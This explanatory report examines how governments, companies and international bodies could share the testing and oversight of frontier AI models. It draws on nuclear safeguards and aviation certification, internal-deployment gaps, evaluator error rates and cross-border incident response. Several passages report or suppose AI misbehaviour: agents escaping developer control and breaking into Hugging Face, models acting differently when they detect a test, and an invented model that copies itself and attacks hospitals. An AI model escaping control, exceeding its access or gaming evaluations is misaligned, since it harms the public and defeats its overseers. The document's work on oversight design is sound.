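| Set the standard | Governments coordinate common standards; a new institution might set them | National authorities establish or recognise standards, within a common framework |
| Design the test | Companies include testing in their safety protocols | Governments, researchers and developers share tools and methods |
| Run the test | Mandatory before release, with enough access for qualified independent evaluators | Developers support independent evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
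| Interpret the result | Countries in every region get access to trusted evaluation | Signatories publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
| Decide on release | Nobody named, but the institution could convene states when a model crosses a threshold | Nobody named, but developers promise to be able to shut down models they control |
| Check compliance | The institution could "enable verification" | National authorities oversee compliance, with independent third parties |

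Neither text gives an international body the power to stop a release or explains who would settle a disagreement like the one over Heron's three successes in 20 attempts. They differ most on who sets the standard and who checks that companies meet it. Under the Call, an international institution might eventually set the standard and help with the checks. Under the Paris text, national authorities would keep both jobs, so a country without a competent authority would get better information but have no more control than it does now.

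The Call is also stricter about testing before release, which its signatories want to be mandatory. In Paris, developers agreed to support outside evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", a promise a company could keep without changing anything it does. The French group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

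However, the Paris signatories made some promises that outsiders could check fairly soon. They agreed to create a public repository for material such as test methods and results. If they use it to publish results for named models, they will go further than the international network, whose members did not name the models in some joint tests. The developers also promised that their shutdown mechanisms would cover training and internal use, which is where OpenAI lost control of its agents in the summer. The Call's wording on a new institution is bolder, but it only has governments "explore" the idea, which could take years.

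The official pages list these signatories, with the Call as it stood at its launch:

| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| The Call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and, for the EU, the European Commission |
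| The Paris Declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |

The Call therefore began with 20 countries and the Commission, and it stayed open to others. When the Dutch government published it a day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The Paris signatories cite the Call as part of the groundwork for their own text, so the two aren't rivals. Together they cover eight of the international network's ten members, all but South Korea and the United States.

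The nine companies that signed in Paris were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. The American and Chinese governments, which have the most power over frontier models, signed neither text.

Some governments are cooperating without waiting for a larger agreement. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), under which AISI and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, plan to share good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The statement creates no legal obligations and benefits only two rich countries that already trust each other. But it required only two ministers and one meeting in Oslo, while Norway's proposal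 for a world institution needs the agreement of states that haven't yet said they want one.

Britain did not sign the Call at its launch, but Stanciuc reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China.

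## What do nuclear safeguards and aviation safety teach about dividing the work?

Governments that want a global AI agreement could borrow from two industries in which companies, states and an international body share the checking. In nuclear energy, plant operators count their material, national authorities keep accounts of it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify both. In aviation, manufacturers test their aircraft, national authorities certify them, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits the authorities. In both, companies do much of the measuring. The main difference is that IAEA inspectors visit individual plants, while ICAO auditors examine governments.

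### How inspectors keep track of plutonium

Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspection to check that states don't turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Its 2022 glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture.

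Suppose a fuel plant starts the month with 100 kg of plutonium oxide, receives 40 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 90 kg left.

1. The operator measures the stock and finds only 82 kg, so 8 kg is missing.
2. The national authority, which may carry out its own inspections, enters the plant's figures in the country's accounts and reports them to the agency.
3. The agency's inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's report, take samples, test the operator's measuring equipment, and check their own seals and cameras.

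The shortfall might be a measuring error or plutonium stuck in the equipment. But 8 kg is one significant quantity, so the inspectors have to consider whether the state took it. A state that wanted to hide the loss could record the missing plutonium as shipped, or borrow plutonium from another plant on the day of the inspection. This is why inspectors also compare one plant's shipments with another's receipts.

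They have to work quickly. The agency estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium oxide into metal parts for a bomb in one to three weeks. Plutonium in spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, because the state would first have to separate it. The traditional goals are to detect a loss of plutonium oxide within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. A state could therefore make the metal parts from plutonium oxide before the one-month deadline, though it would still have to assemble the weapon.

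These numbers are less exact than they look. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that an advisory group proposed the detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and that the agency accepted them as such. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* says the agency no longer applies them everywhere. Plutonium is also hard to measure in bulk. If a plant processed 8,000 kg a year and could measure it only to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing had been stolen.

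Checking a state's accounts also cannot uncover a plant that the state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned of secret nuclear sites in Iraq, even though Iraq had a safeguards agreement with the agency. The agency then began to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 its member states approved a model agreement that gave inspectors more information and access.

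The agency also began to consider intelligence from national governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the agency protects this material by showing it to very few staff, who sign non-disclosure agreements. An international AI body could use the same method to learn about a classified test, though it would sometimes have to judge a government's claim without seeing how the government knew.

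### What could inspectors count in AI?

Specialised computer chips are probably AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. They are physical objects, only a few manufacturers make them, and a developer needs thousands to train a frontier model. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry of chip owners, with a unique number for each chip. Countries would also license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and the operators would have to account for every chip they bought.

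Inspectors could then estimate how much computing a developer can do. Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model from earlier, has 10,000 chips that each perform 500 trillion useful operations a second. They would reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 23 days, and 100,000 chips would reach it in a little over two days. This interval is AI's nearest equivalent to the time a state needs to turn plutonium into bomb parts. It is short enough that monthly visits could miss a whole training run, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring.

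The threshold would also go out of date. If researchers learned to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing, the company could build Heron with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and stay well below the EU's level. Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to keep adjusting such thresholds. Plutonium doesn't become more efficient, so the agency has been able to use the same 8 kg figure for decades.

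Chip accounts help little once training is over. A good enough count will reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium, because the plant will have 8 kg less. But if someone copies Heron's weights, the developer still has the weights and all its chips. The thief can also run the model on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it, so there may be no large data centre for inspectors to find.

A model's abilities also can't be weighed the way nuclear material can. Two competent laboratories that weigh the same piece of plutonium should get nearly the same answer, but institutes in the international network got quite different scores when they gave one model the same reading test. It's unclear what would count as diverting a model to a forbidden purpose, since a company can use Heron to find flaws in its own computer network and a criminal can use the same ability to break in.

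The nuclear system also depends on a promise with no equivalent in AI. Most countries have agreed by treaty not to make nuclear weapons, and inspectors check that they comply. The United States and China are among the five states the treaty allows to have them. These states give the agency a list of civil facilities, and it chooses which to inspect. An AI agency with the same rules would have more power over countries without frontier developers than over the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

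Counting chips could still help a government or an international body discover an undeclared training run. Someone would then have to test the model, and the nuclear system offers little guidance on that.

### The 2026 debate over an "IAEA for AI"

Politicians still make the comparison despite these differences. In September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, argued that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons (AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026)). She thinks the United States and China must reach an agreement to protect humanity, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian report of the same interview.

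"Like nuclear weapons" could refer to the IAEA, whose inspectors mainly check civil material, or to the treaties that limited American and Russian warheads, under which the two governments inspected each other. A-Baki's emphasis on Presidents Trump and Xi is closer to the treaties. Such an agreement would need only two signatures to begin with, but it would give other countries no say.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is more sceptical. In July he told a Russian state news agency that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance, because it is almost impossible to grasp what is happening in Russia, China and the United States. The headline of RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) describes him as opposing global control of AI. But he did want some common criteria, and he suggested working with the leading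 AI companies to obtain certain minimum guarantees, much as his agency works with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company.

Grossi's doubts deserve weight because he knows better than almost anyone how hard it is to verify what a state is doing. However, his agency deals with nuclear companies under formal agreements with their governments, whereas an AI developer that had only made a voluntary promise could stop cooperating.

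He was also a candidate for Secretary-General, as Idiart reported in August (*Rafael Grossi*, 2026). The United States and China can each veto a candidate, so both he and A-Baki had a reason not to offend either government. Neither candidate demanded inspections of American or Chinese laboratories in these interviews.

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI version of the IAEA is unlikely because verification is technically almost impossible. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he points to the secrecy of advanced work, the huge number of users and the ease of building AI into other products. This is a strong argument against trying to monitor everything people do with AI, but a weaker one against monitoring the largest training runs, which are much harder to hide.

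António Guterres, the current Secretary-General, wants something between these positions. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in his speech to the Security Council on 24 November, he called for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of AI, with independent oversight. He named aviation and nuclear energy among the technologies that people trust because their makers are held to account. Aircraft makers, however, are held to account without international inspectors in their factories.

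Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on international bodies, suggests asking which functions AI governance needs instead of which institution it should copy. Microsoft builds AI and may well prefer several loosely connected bodies to one with inspectors. The advice is still sensible, because governments could count chips as they count plutonium and divide up the testing of models as they do for aircraft.

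### How aviation authorities share the work

Before an airline can fly a new kind of aircraft around the world, the work passes through several organisations:

1. The manufacturer designs the aircraft, tests it and gathers evidence that it meets the safety rules.
2. The aviation authority in the manufacturer's country examines the evidence and certifies the design. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).
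3. Authorities in other countries accept the certificate, usually after a more limited review.
4. ICAO, a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for national authorities and audits whether they can apply them.

ICAO publishes how well each state complies with its standards, but it doesn't certify aircraft and can't ground them. Other states decide how to respond. The FAA also makes its own assessments, and if it finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the EU have related rules, so airlines may lose some of their most profitable routes if their government neglects safety oversight.

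Countries can also get help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the authorities resolved a significant safety concern. An AI body would need to offer similar help.

Trager and colleagues stress that ICAO produces little of this safety directly. Most of it comes from the national authorities, regional bodies, airlines and airports that work to its standards. ICAO can stay small because these organisations are competent, and AI doesn't yet have enough organisations like them.

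### What the Boeing 737 MAX did to trust in American certificates

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, because it doesn't have enough engineers to do it all. In 2017 it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

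MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could activate it. During development, Boeing increased how far each activation could move part of the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers did not know about the change, and the FAA had left much of the assessment of MCAS to Boeing. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud.

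The failure happened because the FAA no longer understood an important part of the aircraft well enough to question what Boeing told it. Delegation alone doesn't explain the failure, since the FAA had relied on it during decades in which flying became much safer. An AI institute could easily end up in the same position if a developer retrained a model after the tests without telling the institute.

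Other countries normally follow the authority that certified an aircraft. But China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the day after the second crash, and the EU's aviation authority did the same on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, was still defending it that day and grounded it only on 13 March.

The loss of trust lasted much longer. The FAA cleared a modified MAX to fly in November 2020. The EU's authority did its own review and flight tests rather than simply accept that decision, and it waited until January 2021 to clear the plane. China approved the MAX in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume regular passenger flights with it until January 2023. Trade tensions with the United States may explain some of that delay.

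Mutual recognition therefore works best when someone else can check. Europe had the experienced engineers and aircraft industry it needed to reach its own conclusion, while a small country could only choose whom to believe. ICAO's audits would probably not have helped, because they examine whether an authority has suitable laws, staff and procedures, and the FAA had all three. In AI, the British institute may be the only foreign government body with enough experience to make this kind of independent check. Even then, a mistake might go unnoticed for longer than in aviation, because a model with an undetected dangerous ability may cause no obvious accident until someone uses that ability.

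### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would adapt the aviation system to AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, and would leave companies and models to national regulators. The group included academics from several universities and two people from Microsoft. With Heron, it might work like this:

1. The organisation agrees minimum standards with national regulators.
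2. Heron's home country puts them into law. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, developers need a licence to train models with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and large data centres may not serve unlicensed developers.
3. The company or a third-party evaluator tests Heron, and the national regulator decides whether the company may release it, and on what terms.
4. The organisation audits the country. It checks whether the law meets the standard and whether the regulator can enforce it, but it doesn't test Heron.
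5. If the country fails, other members ban imports of its AI and of goods that companies made with it. They can also stop exporting advanced chips to the country.

The division of work would then be close to that in aviation:

| Task | Nuclear safeguards | Aviation | Proposed AI organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | The agency, under agreements with states | ICAO sets a minimum; national authorities add detail | The organisation sets a minimum with national regulators |
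| Measure or test | The operator, with independent checks by the agency | The manufacturer | The developer or a third-party evaluator |
| Interpret the result | The agency | The authority in the manufacturer's country | The national regulator |
| Decide what happens | The agency's board and the UN Security Council | Each country, for its own airspace | The national regulator; other countries control imports |
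| Check the checker | Inspectors verify the state's accounts | ICAO audits national authorities | The organisation audits national regulators |

This would keep most commercial secrets in the developer's own country, because a developer would show its unreleased model only to its own regulator. States have good reason to worry about leaks, since some are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. A country too small to have its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would have to impose any penalties itself.

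The trade sanction is meant to avoid a political fight over each punishment. When a state breaks a nuclear safeguards agreement, the IAEA can refer it to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. Under the AI proposal, each member would write the import ban into its own law in advance, and the organisation could refuse to certify a country that had no such ban. Members would then punish a violation automatically, and a government that wanted leniency would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

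But customs officers can identify a foreign aircraft more easily than a car whose brakes an engineer designed with Heron's help. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that export controls would have to change. An import ban could work reasonably well against a company that sells access to its model through large cloud providers, but it would do very little about open-weight models.

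National certification also fails to distinguish between developers in the same country. A careful developer would lose its foreign customers if its government's failings left the country uncertified, while a careless one could benefit from its country's certificate until the regulator caught it. Even one of the world's most respected regulators, the US Federal Aviation Administration, approved the 737 MAX with a dangerous flaw. An international AI organisation would need some way to order a second test of a particular model when it had reason to doubt the first.

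### Could it work without the United States or China?

The United States would probably fail the audit, because it has no federal licence for frontier models. If the members followed their own rules, they would then have to ban most of the world's leading models, along with a vast range of goods that American companies had made with them. Few governments would be willing to do that. Aviation sanctions are much easier to impose, because a country that bans one unsafe foreign airline can still use plenty of others.

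The members could instead threaten to withhold equipment, but the threat would not be very credible. The most advanced AI chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so a few governments could seriously damage American AI development. But American companies design most of these chips, and the United States helps defend the Netherlands and Taiwan.

An organisation with the United States but without China looks more feasible. Its members would host most frontier developers and include enough large markets to make certification valuable. The export sanction would add less than it seems to, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers could also continue releasing open-weight models, which members could do little to keep out of their markets.

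The United States and China do have some reasons to join. Trager and colleagues argue that the great powers share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping dangerous models away from small groups that could threaten them. The organisation could also reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would make membership more attractive to both countries, but others would lose some influence.

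Countries could also leave later. Trager and colleagues warn that if membership required the import bans, the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade of other members dropping their bans or leaving. A looser agreement would survive a departure more easily, but it would give countries less reason to stay.

If neither great power joined, willing countries could still start with a smaller version, which Trager and colleagues call a club. Its members could agree on standards more quickly and would trust each other with more information, though countries outside might not accept its judgements. The EU already has a regulator that can keep a dangerous model off its market, but the regulator lacks the testers that the British institute has. A club that included both the EU and Britain could let a foreign developer apply for approval of a single model, as aviation authorities let foreign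 manufacturers do for an aircraft. American and Chinese companies could then keep selling to the club's members without waiting for their governments to join, but only if they submitted their models for testing.

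## Where could a division of the work break down?

A club of competent regulators could test only the models that developers submitted, and developers start using their models long before submitting them. It can also become unclear later who is responsible, such as when a new version replaces the one an institute tested, when two institutes disagree, when a developer publishes a model's weights, or when an attack crosses a border.

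### Models at work before any outside test

AI companies use their most capable models internally, for instance to write code and help develop the next model. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. This version may also be able to change the company's experimental code and start training runs, which no customer's chatbot could do. A national institute that tests the public version of Heron, the invented model from earlier, may therefore learn little about the version already in use inside the company.

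Outsiders have few ways to find out about that version. When a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists report what they find. A model that only employees use gets none of this scrutiny. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026 and found that each could miss such a model.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What officials receive | Main gap |
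|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, once the company builds the model into a system for its own use | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | The detailed report on a model is due only when the company puts it on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the use is "extensive" | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | The law doesn't define "extensive" or make developers register |
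| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if the use is "extensive" | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Developers must register, but needn't list their internal models |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill | Partly | Code, training data and weights, on request | Its ban on unapproved use applies only once a model leaves the company |

The federal bill would give officials the strongest powers, but they couldn't request the weights of a model they don't know exists. The state laws partly avoid this problem by making companies send regular summaries, though these contain the company's conclusions without the test data behind them. Regulators get access earlier in other dangerous industries. American nuclear inspectors work on site at power plants, and drug companies must show the regulator their plans before they begin a trial.

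The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing at the time, so the danger is real. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Releasing a model takes legal work, filters and extra training, none of which helps a company build the next one. A company racing to automate its own research might therefore keep its best models to itself for longer. This is a forecast, and companies also need sales to pay for their computing, but the incentive to delay release is clear.

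One remedy is a compulsory wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic called for laws to slow the process by which AI improves AI. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the proposed law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. Fourteen days include ten working days, half the time the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. A wait also achieves little unless somebody uses it to test the model. One of the five principles in Amodei's essay addresses this by calling for embedded evaluators with employee-like access, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

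Patel would also require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel argues that safeguards too weak for the public are also too weak for a model that is designing the next generation of AI. The argument is strong for a model that might act on its own, but weaker for one whose main danger is misuse by strangers, because a company can vet its employees but not its customers.

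A more cautious proposal would place the wait before staff use the model for anything except safety testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the company send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact weights and then test that version for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. Any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so an auditor with access could check that the company was using the version it had tested. The company could keep training the model during the wait, because having to stop would give it a reason to submit fewer versions.

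The fingerprint shows which version the company tested, but not how well it ran the tests. Outsiders would still have to take part. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but it had not yet named a partner or set terms of access, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). The agreements it announced in November filled some of that gap, but they are voluntary.

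### Verdicts on a model that has already changed

If a full test of Heron took four weeks and its developer released a new version every three, each result would arrive a week after the company had replaced the version tested. The testers could keep up by skipping versions, but customers would then be using some versions that nobody outside the company had examined.

Inside a company, a model may not even have distinct versions. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it every day in February while connecting it to more tools. By March the model may be able to do far more than it could in January. The EU's Code requires a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, and the two state laws let companies write their own criteria for updating what they disclose. In each case the company decides which changes matter. Its staff could honestly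 judge each of 40 changes to be trivial, even if together they made a model that was mediocre at hacking good at it. A better trigger would be the cumulative change since the last outside test.

Evaluators are already short of time, as the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were, and tests may have to get longer as models improve. The LessWrong post gives this as a reason to extend the waiting period, because some problems appear only when a model works for a long time, remembers earlier tasks or cooperates with many copies of itself. An institute can run several copies of a test at once, but it will have trouble shortening a task that takes a model almost two days, as the Zero Energy task did for GPT-6 Astra.

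Testers could reduce the delay by starting during training, so that they already know the model when the final version arrives. They could also run quick automated tests on every version and reserve the slow expert work for versions whose scores jump. This would miss dangers that the quick tests don't measure, so experts would still need to examine some versions chosen at random.

A fixed waiting period solves the problem by slowing the developer to the testers' speed, but it would delay repairs as well as new abilities. Under the LessWrong proposal, an auditor could let a company use one version early to deal with an emergency, such as an older model that is already causing damage. That exception looks necessary, but it would give companies a strong incentive to claim emergencies.

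### Two institutes, two verdicts

An evaluation that finishes in time may still contradict another one. A British team might turn off Heron's safeguards, give it 40 hours and find that it can take over a corporate network, while a team in another country leaves the safeguards on, gives it five hours and finds that it can't. Both teams would have measured correctly, but Heron's developer would quote the milder result, and a government without its own institute wouldn't know which to believe.

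The international network's pilot produced a small version of this disagreement over one model's reading scores. Evaluators may also reach different conclusions about the same model if they classify risks differently or set their red teams different tasks, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference.

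Few governments have prepared for such a dispute. Qiao and colleagues examined public information from 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for recognising each other's certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing decisions across borders. The researchers scored these as a single item, so we can't tell from the figure which part is usually missing. They also chose countries partly because information was available, and the figure may be lower elsewhere.

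Many disagreements would disappear if each institute stated clearly what it had tested. Qiao and colleagues want evaluators to distinguish a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains once its safeguards are on. In the example, the British institute measured Heron's abilities and the other measured something closer to the remaining risk, so both results could be useful to a government. The institutes could also exchange logs, as the three teams in the pilot did.

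Real differences between the institutes would remain, and somebody has to decide what happens to Heron while they try to resolve them. Applying the stricter verdict would let any institute block a release, while applying the milder one would mean that a developer needs to convince only one institute.

### Would more evaluators help?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice between those rules matters. Suppose three evaluators test every model. Each misses a real danger 30% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe model 10% of the time. For now, assume their errors are independent, so one evaluator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

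Suppose a company, a national institute and an international body each evaluate a dangerous model, and each has an independent 30% chance of missing the danger. If all three must clear a model before release, this one is released only when all three miss the danger, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If one clearance is enough, it is released unless all three catch the danger. They all catch it 34.3% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the model is released 65.7% of the time. A single evaluator would clear it 30% of the time, so adding two more makes the public less safe if any one of them can approve a release.

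Governments could unintentionally create a system in which one institute's approval is enough, even if others have rejected the model. If countries recognise each other's certificates and developers can choose where to apply, a developer can keep applying until one institute clears its model. Requiring developers to disclose every application would help, as would assigning each model to an institute in advance.

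The strict rule looks excellent until the errors stop being independent. Evaluators may use the same software, hire from the same companies or follow the same published guidance. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which could mislead every evaluator at once. Suppose that such a shared blind spot accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points. In 20% of cases, all three then miss the danger together. In the other 80%, each has a 12.5% chance of missing it independently, which preserves the overall rate of 30%. The dangerous model now passes all three with a probability of

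0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.202,

or about 20%, more than seven times the earlier figure.

The strict rule also blocks safe models. Even with independent errors, all three evaluators clear a safe model only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so the rule blocks 27.1% of safe models. The table also includes a majority rule, which requires only two clearances.

| Clearances needed | Dangerous model passes, independent errors | Dangerous model passes, shared blind spot | Safe model blocked, independent errors |
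|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.7% | 20.2% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 23.4% | 2.8% |
| One of three | 65.7% | 46.4% | 0.1% |

If evaluators' errors are independent, there is a good case for using the strict rule when the danger is grave, because it stops far more dangerous models than a majority vote does. If the evaluators share the blind spot, the strict rule stops only about three more of every hundred dangerous models than a majority vote. It also blocks nearly ten times as many safe models if false alarms are still independent. Developers would complain about those delays with some justification, and evaluators might come under pressure to ignore their own alarms.

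More evaluators help only if their methods differ and the decision rule is sound. Three institutes that run the same automated test provide little more assurance than one. It would be better for one to attack the safeguards, another to examine the model's internal states, and a third to investigate how the company uses the model. A single alarm could lead to a further test by a different method instead of an automatic ban, so that fewer safe models are blocked.

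Evaluators' real error rates are hard to measure, because a danger that every evaluator missed leaves no record until it does harm. Evaluators could estimate their rates by testing models in which someone else had hidden a dangerous ability. Comparing which hidden abilities each evaluator missed would also reveal some of their shared blind spots.

### A release that nobody can take back

All these rules depend on somebody still being able to withhold or change a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, evaluators who later find the model unsafe can only warn people.

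On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published a joint report on how far such models have spread from China into American business. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used and that much of this use was hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from.

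The investigators studied the rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that an Airbnb assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen models handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the total number of companies using Chinese models is unknown. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) reports that businesses choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise.

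Bot Mutiny notes that Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor kept a commercial agreement with one. This matters for evaluation because regulators usually control a foreign product through its seller or importer. A company that downloads free model weights and runs them on American servers may have no continuing relationship with the developer, which would leave regulators with no supplier they could order to recall the model.

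Customer service is a fairly harmless use, but more dangerous abilities can be distributed the same way. The Homeland Security Committee cites an unnamed American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview only five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool with a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

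These claims need some care because the report's two chairmen are Republicans who want to promote American alternatives, and the developer that tested Zhipu's model competes with Zhipu. NIST's finding that the model was the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks is more independent, but it doesn't confirm that the model equals Mythos Preview. Even so, a five-month gap fits the four to seven months AISI had measured earlier in the year.

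The committees recommend a "bill of materials" for AI, which would list the models a product contains. If an institute found a hidden flaw in a Qwen model, a hospital could use the list to check whether any of its software was affected. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. These measures would protect organisations that follow the rules, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading a model. The committees also want American open-weight models, which couldn't be recalled after release either.

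Testing before the weights are public would do more. Qiao and colleagues recommend releasing open models in phases, according to their abilities and the risk of misuse. A developer could first offer Heron through an interface it controls and publish the weights only if outside testers found nothing alarming. One of the report's three leaders works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and staff from Alibaba Cloud contributed, so the idea has some support in China. But the report doesn't represent those institutions' positions, and a developer in a hurry to win users could ignore it.

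Governments can at least use tests of closed models to forecast what open-weight models will be able to do. If an open-weight model is likely to have Mythos Preview's abilities within about five months, banks can use an evaluation from April to estimate how long they have to strengthen their networks. This works only if the institute promptly warns people who can act on it, including those abroad.

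### An incident that belongs to nobody

Suppose a copy of Heron escapes its American developer's control, runs on rented servers in Ireland and attacks hospitals in Kenya. The developer understands the model but can't see the servers. The cloud company can switch off the servers but doesn't know which of its customers is Heron. Kenya's government sees the damage without knowing that an AI system caused it. AISI, in London, has tested Heron and might recognise its methods, but nobody in Kenya has a reason to contact it.

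In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that policies for frontier AI focus on preventing harm and include very little on what several organisations should do together when prevention fails. Companies' frameworks contain clear triggers for their own staff, but they don't cover awkward combinations, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory, or a model that has copied itself elsewhere but can't improve itself. In a crisis, the people who need to cooperate may be discussing such a case for the first time.

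This gap has an economic cause, since a company that keeps an emergency team ready pays the full cost while much of the benefit goes to others. Companies also like to keep their intentions vague, because a published plan limits what they can do later. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which people had to contribute money to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much would be enough, even among people who wanted it to succeed.

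Existing duties to report incidents help only a little. Kwon and Casper found that New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the recipients named in California's law are all American, so Kenya would depend on one of them to pass on the warning. Reporting also depends on the developer knowing about the incident, which OpenAI at first did not in the Hugging Face case.

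Other countries are not much better prepared. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, only about a quarter of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. More than half took part in international bodies and shared standards, but fewer than 30% had such arrangements for cross-border notification and joint exercises.

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run roughly like this:

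1. An independent panel writes a set of plausible emergencies.
2. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan for every emergency that concerns them. It states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
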